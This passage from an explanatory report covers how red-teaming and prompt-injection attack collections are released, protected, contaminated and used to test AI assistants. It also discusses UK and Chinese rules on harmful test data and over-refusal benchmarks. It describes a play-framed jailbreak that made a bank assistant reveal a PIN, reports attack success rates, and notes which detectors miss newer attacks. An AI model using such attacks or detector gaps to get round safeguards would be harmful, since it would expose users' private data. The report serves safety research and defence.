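The models were especially poor at noticing that a question was incomplete. A customer who asked the bank "What's the fee?" without naming an account would usually get a figure instead of a request for clarification. When the models answered such questions, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

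A model with access to sources still needs to abstain when a search finds nothing relevant. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Training can make models more willing to reject a question's assumptions, but they then reject some that are true. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked image models about things that weren't in the picture, such as the colour of a missing chair. Qwen2-VL-7B was right about 85% of the time when asked whether a plausible but absent object was there, but it objected only 58% of the time when the question assumed the object was present. It often answered questions about objects that it could correctly identify as absent.

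The researchers trained models on 20,000 preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which one answer clearly rejected a false assumption and the other accepted it. Rejections by Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 58% to 83%. A separate test included questions about objects that really were present:

| Model | Absent object, handled correctly | Present object, handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 0.5% | 100% |
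| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 19.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 28.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 52.4% | 75.9% |

LLaVA had a perfect score before training because it accepted nearly every assumption. Khayatan and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile where false claims are dangerous. For ordinary use, it depends on how often people ask about absent objects, and most questions are probably about present ones. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 56 percentage points on questions about absent objects and lost 18 on questions about present ones, so its overall accuracy improves only if more than about a quarter of the questions are about absent objects.

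## Storing and sharing collections of harmful material

A bank could help other banks by publishing a jailbreak framed as a play that got its AI assistant to reveal a PIN, along with examples of the assistant's insecure code and invented fees, but this could also help people who want PINs. Even if the bank keeps the collection private, it has to protect the people who label it and the customers whose words it contains. A few kinds of harmful material are illegal to hold for any purpose.

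### Four decisions about release

When Ganguli and colleagues published their collection of attacks in 2022, they set out the arguments for and against doing so. Other researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers and study automated attacks without paying to collect their own. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing had brought the total to at least ten times that. But people could also use the data to train a harmful model or find weaknesses in products already in use. Readers could come across upsetting text, and critics could embarrass Anthropic by publicising the worst answers.

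The worry about harmful models had a recent precedent in a model that an independent researcher trained on abusive 4chan posts in June 2022 and later released. But the researcher didn't need a red-teaming collection, because 4chan is public. A release helps wrongdoers less when similar material is already available, so the case is stronger for publishing insults than for publishing attacks that currently work on a bank's assistant.

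The team published after consulting academics and representatives of three AI companies, who generally favoured publication. They were still uneasy about having decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such decisions. The organisers of the three later contests on attacking agents didn't settle on a common practice either.

| Collection | What the public gets | What the organisers keep back |
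|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attacks, model replies and ratings | Text that a filter identified as personal data |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | All the distinct prompts, with annotations, the contest platform and most of the defences | One commercial Microsoft classifier, though its verdicts are public |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Example attacks and model scores | The collection of attacks |
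| Dziemian and colleagues | The test environments and 95 attacks | The other 2,584 attacks in the test set |

Full release helps small developers most. A company that could never run a contest can download the email attacks and test its own assistant the same day. Attackers get the same prompts, labelled with the defence each one faced and whether it got through. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point to the defensive value of the data. It is only weak evidence for publishing that nobody in the contest's second phase got an attack past all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini, because the organisers could have made the same improvements without publishing the data. They also changed several defences at once, so nobody can tell how much the first phase's attacks contributed.

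Dziemian and colleagues gave different groups different levels of access to their attacks. Each participating laboratory received all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything. Other developers can try their own attacks in the public test environments or ask the organisers to run the full test on their model.

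This arrangement gives large laboratories a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. A university or small company can find out that its model is vulnerable, but can't train on the attacks that show why. The 95 public attacks are of limited use for training, because they worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and failed on every closed model in the contest. People who run Qwen bear most of the risk from publishing these attacks. Alibaba isn't among the partners named in the paper, and even if it improved the model, copies already downloaded would stay the same.

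### Releasing part of a collection

Anyone can also use a set of harmful requests and answers to undo a model's safety training. Publishing only the requests makes this harder and keeps any dangerous facts in the answers private. This works well for questions about weapons, which reveal little by themselves, but does almost nothing for prompt injections, because the prompt is the harmful part. Without the bad answers, defenders also have no rejected outputs for preference pairs and no complete exchanges for training a classifier.

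Gated access, in which the owner approves each user, keeps out casual downloaders while letting approved researchers train on the text. It requires someone who can judge applicants fairly, and it tends to favour people at well-known institutions. It also fails permanently if one approved user leaks the collection.

Delaying publication gives developers time to fix their systems. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the email contest's attacks unchanged on GPT-5, which was released after the contest, they worked 22.8% of the time, compared with 58% on the older GPT-4o. This suggests that waiting for a new generation of models would have reduced the danger without removing it, and many products keep using older models for some time.

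### When a test becomes training data

Publishing a collection can also ruin it as a test. If a public list of jailbreaks ends up in a model's training data, through refusal training or web crawling, the model may refuse every prompt on the list and still comply with a new jailbreak. Hallucination tests such as TruthfulQA have the same weakness.

Scores on older public tests have been a poor guide to how well models resist prompt injection. Meta SecAlign, which its developers trained with DPO to resist such attacks, had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier tests but 32% on the email attacks. GPT-5's rate was at most 0.2% on a group of earlier agent tests and 22.8% on the emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gap to the older tests having only 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, which defences can overfit.

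These gaps don't prove that anyone trained on the older tests. The email attacks may be harder, since people refined them over many attempts. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to write new attacks as similar as possible to the old ones and see whether models did worse on the new ones.

One precaution is a canary string, a long random code that the publisher puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If someone gives a trained model the first 16 characters of a 32-character hexadecimal code and it supplies the rest, the file was almost certainly in its training data, because the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

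Markers work only if developers look for them. People can also quote the test questions on a forum without the marker code, so a model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the questions.

Searching for exact copies of the questions doesn't solve this. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if even one character changes, but their collection still contained dozens of near-copies of one template. The blocklist in the email contest could also detect rewordings. To build it, the organisers used a program to paraphrase each sentence of the earlier attacks, measured how far the paraphrases strayed from the original, and used those distances to set a separate matching threshold for each sentence. Developers who train on part of the email collection and test on the rest can avoid some leakage more simply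 by keeping all of a team's attacks in the same part.

A private test avoids most accidental leakage. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* proposes a private leaderboard for this reason, and to limit misuse. The attacks from its contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest, so they didn't depend on quirks of the original targets. But when a test is private, outsiders have to trust the organisers' scores. Privately testing a commercial model also usually involves sending every attack to the company's servers, where the company could record it.

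Sharing attacks with laboratories weakens a private test further. A laboratory that receives the attacks on its own models can train its next model on them. If that model then does well on the same test, outsiders cannot tell whether it would also resist other attacks.

Even without leakage, an old test tends to make new models look safer than they are. In the 2026 contest's transfer test, the collected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. Some of that difference is probably real progress, but the organisers had included many of the attacks because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had included none because they worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

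New competitions are the most convincing remedy, and the email contest shows why. The table gives the share of tool-triggering attacks that each detector caught when Abdelnabi and colleagues retested it after the contest. TaskTracker, one of the detectors, looks for changes in a model's activations after the model reads outside text.

| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
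| Microsoft's text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| A language model prompted to act as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

A company that relied on the first phase's results would have overestimated the text classifier and chosen the judge over TaskTracker. The second phase used fewer scenarios, so the new attacks may not account for all of the change, but retesting on the old list of attacks would not have revealed the change.

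Dziemian and colleagues aim to run a new contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Their three-week contest had a $40,000 prize fund, so four a year at that size would cost $160,000 in prizes alone. Changing the scenarios also makes scores hard to compare between quarters. Repeat entrants may reuse their templates, which is a good reason to block rewordings of earlier attacks.

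### The people who read it

Someone has to read at least part of a harmful collection to check its labels. Before starting, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed the safety of content moderators at large technology companies. They then warned workers clearly about what they might see, let attackers choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged everyone to take breaks. Reviewers could preview other workers' transcripts and skip anything they didn't want to read.

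The interviewees also advised paying for time, because quotas add to the stress of the material. The team followed this advice for the reviewers but paid most of the attackers by the task. The reviewers could also talk to one another and the researchers in a chat channel.

The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), their ratings averaged 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for feeling afraid and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But these averages come from 49 responses by 15 people. Even with an average of 0.31, a few responses could have come from someone who was very upset, and anyone who found the work unbearable may have stopped before answering. The team sent the survey by hand and got replies irregularly, so the results can't show whether distress built up over time. Without a comparison group, they also can't show which protections helped.

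Automatic evaluators reduce how much harmful text people have to read, but people will probably still see mainly the cases that are hard for the software to judge or that it rates as especially serious.

### Personal details

A collection of privacy failures contains private information. Some of the attackers in 2022 tried to get addresses, passport numbers and social security numbers out of the model. Ganguli and colleagues searched for these with a regular expression, which matches text in a particular format, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. Before publication they removed all the matches, including fictional ones such as an address the model had made up.

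This kind of filter works best on information with a distinctive format, such as an email address. A customer's four-digit PIN is harder to filter, because a pattern that removed every four-digit number would also remove years and prices. But a filter that works well removes the most useful evidence of how a model leaks personal data. To avoid this, an invented detail can replace the real one, as with the PIN in a preference pair.

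Logs of real users are harder to publish fairly than contest entries. Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants in advance that their submissions would become public, and identified teams only by a code. A bank customer who types a strange request into a chat window is trying to get something done, and may mention an illness or an employer. A colleague might still recognise the customer from those details after the name is removed.

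### Material that is illegal to hold

Developers can't collect negative examples of every harm. British law makes it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. If a developer tests whether an image model will produce such an image and the safeguard fails, the test can be an offence. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes this risk, and the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) notes that developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail. According to AISI, most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect tests.

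Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a way to change this. Since 29 June 2026, it has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The section covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images of adults as well as images of children. It also covers text, since one of the listed offences is possessing written advice on abusing children, which a language model could produce. Parliament has to approve the regulations before anyone can use the defence, and a developer without authorisation can still be prosecuted.

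The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, require fees and make breaches punishable by a fine. AISI is working with the Home Office on the conditions. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be compulsory.

It is less clear whether an authorised tester could keep what a test produces and train a classifier on it. An earlier version of the clause mentioned retaining information. The act instead refers to activities "in connection with" testing technology, so this will probably depend on the regulations and on each tester's conditions.

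The act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate sexual images of children. As of August 2026, the official text still listed this offence as not in force. In its factsheet on the act, the UK government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. Organisations that need to study such tools could get permission through the testing defence.

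### China's question banks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, sets requirements for how developers handle some negative examples. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the authorities. A note to the English translation questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

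The standard requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content and to answer all others, so over-refusal counts as a failure. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider needs one bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. An earlier set of requirements, translated by CSET, already lists a separate bank of questions to refuse.

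With samples of 300, these limits allow 15 mistakes of each kind. At that sample size, a model that would refuse only 93% of all such harmful questions would still pass by chance about one time in ten. As in other tests of over-refusal, the result also depends on how closely the harmless questions resemble the harmful ones.

The standard also describes a broader bank of questions that can make the model produce risky answers. It suggests, among other measures, using this bank to improve the model and then testing the model again. Reusing the same questions would contaminate the test. The standard calls for continuous updates to the bank, which would help if developers test on new questions before training on them.

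Another rule could make public collections of harmful text difficult to use. If more than 5% of a sample from a source contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, developers may not use data from that source for training, and the standard counts an open dataset as a source. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most sets of harmful requests and answers. That probably wasn't the intention, because the Standardization Administration of China also recommends fine-tuning on safety data that annotators have labelled.

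The standard requires a reviewer to approve every item of that labelled data and recommends storing it separately from other data. Providers should also record users' permission before training on what those users type. The standard prescribes training for annotators in law, labelling rules, software and data security, but not in coping with distressing material.
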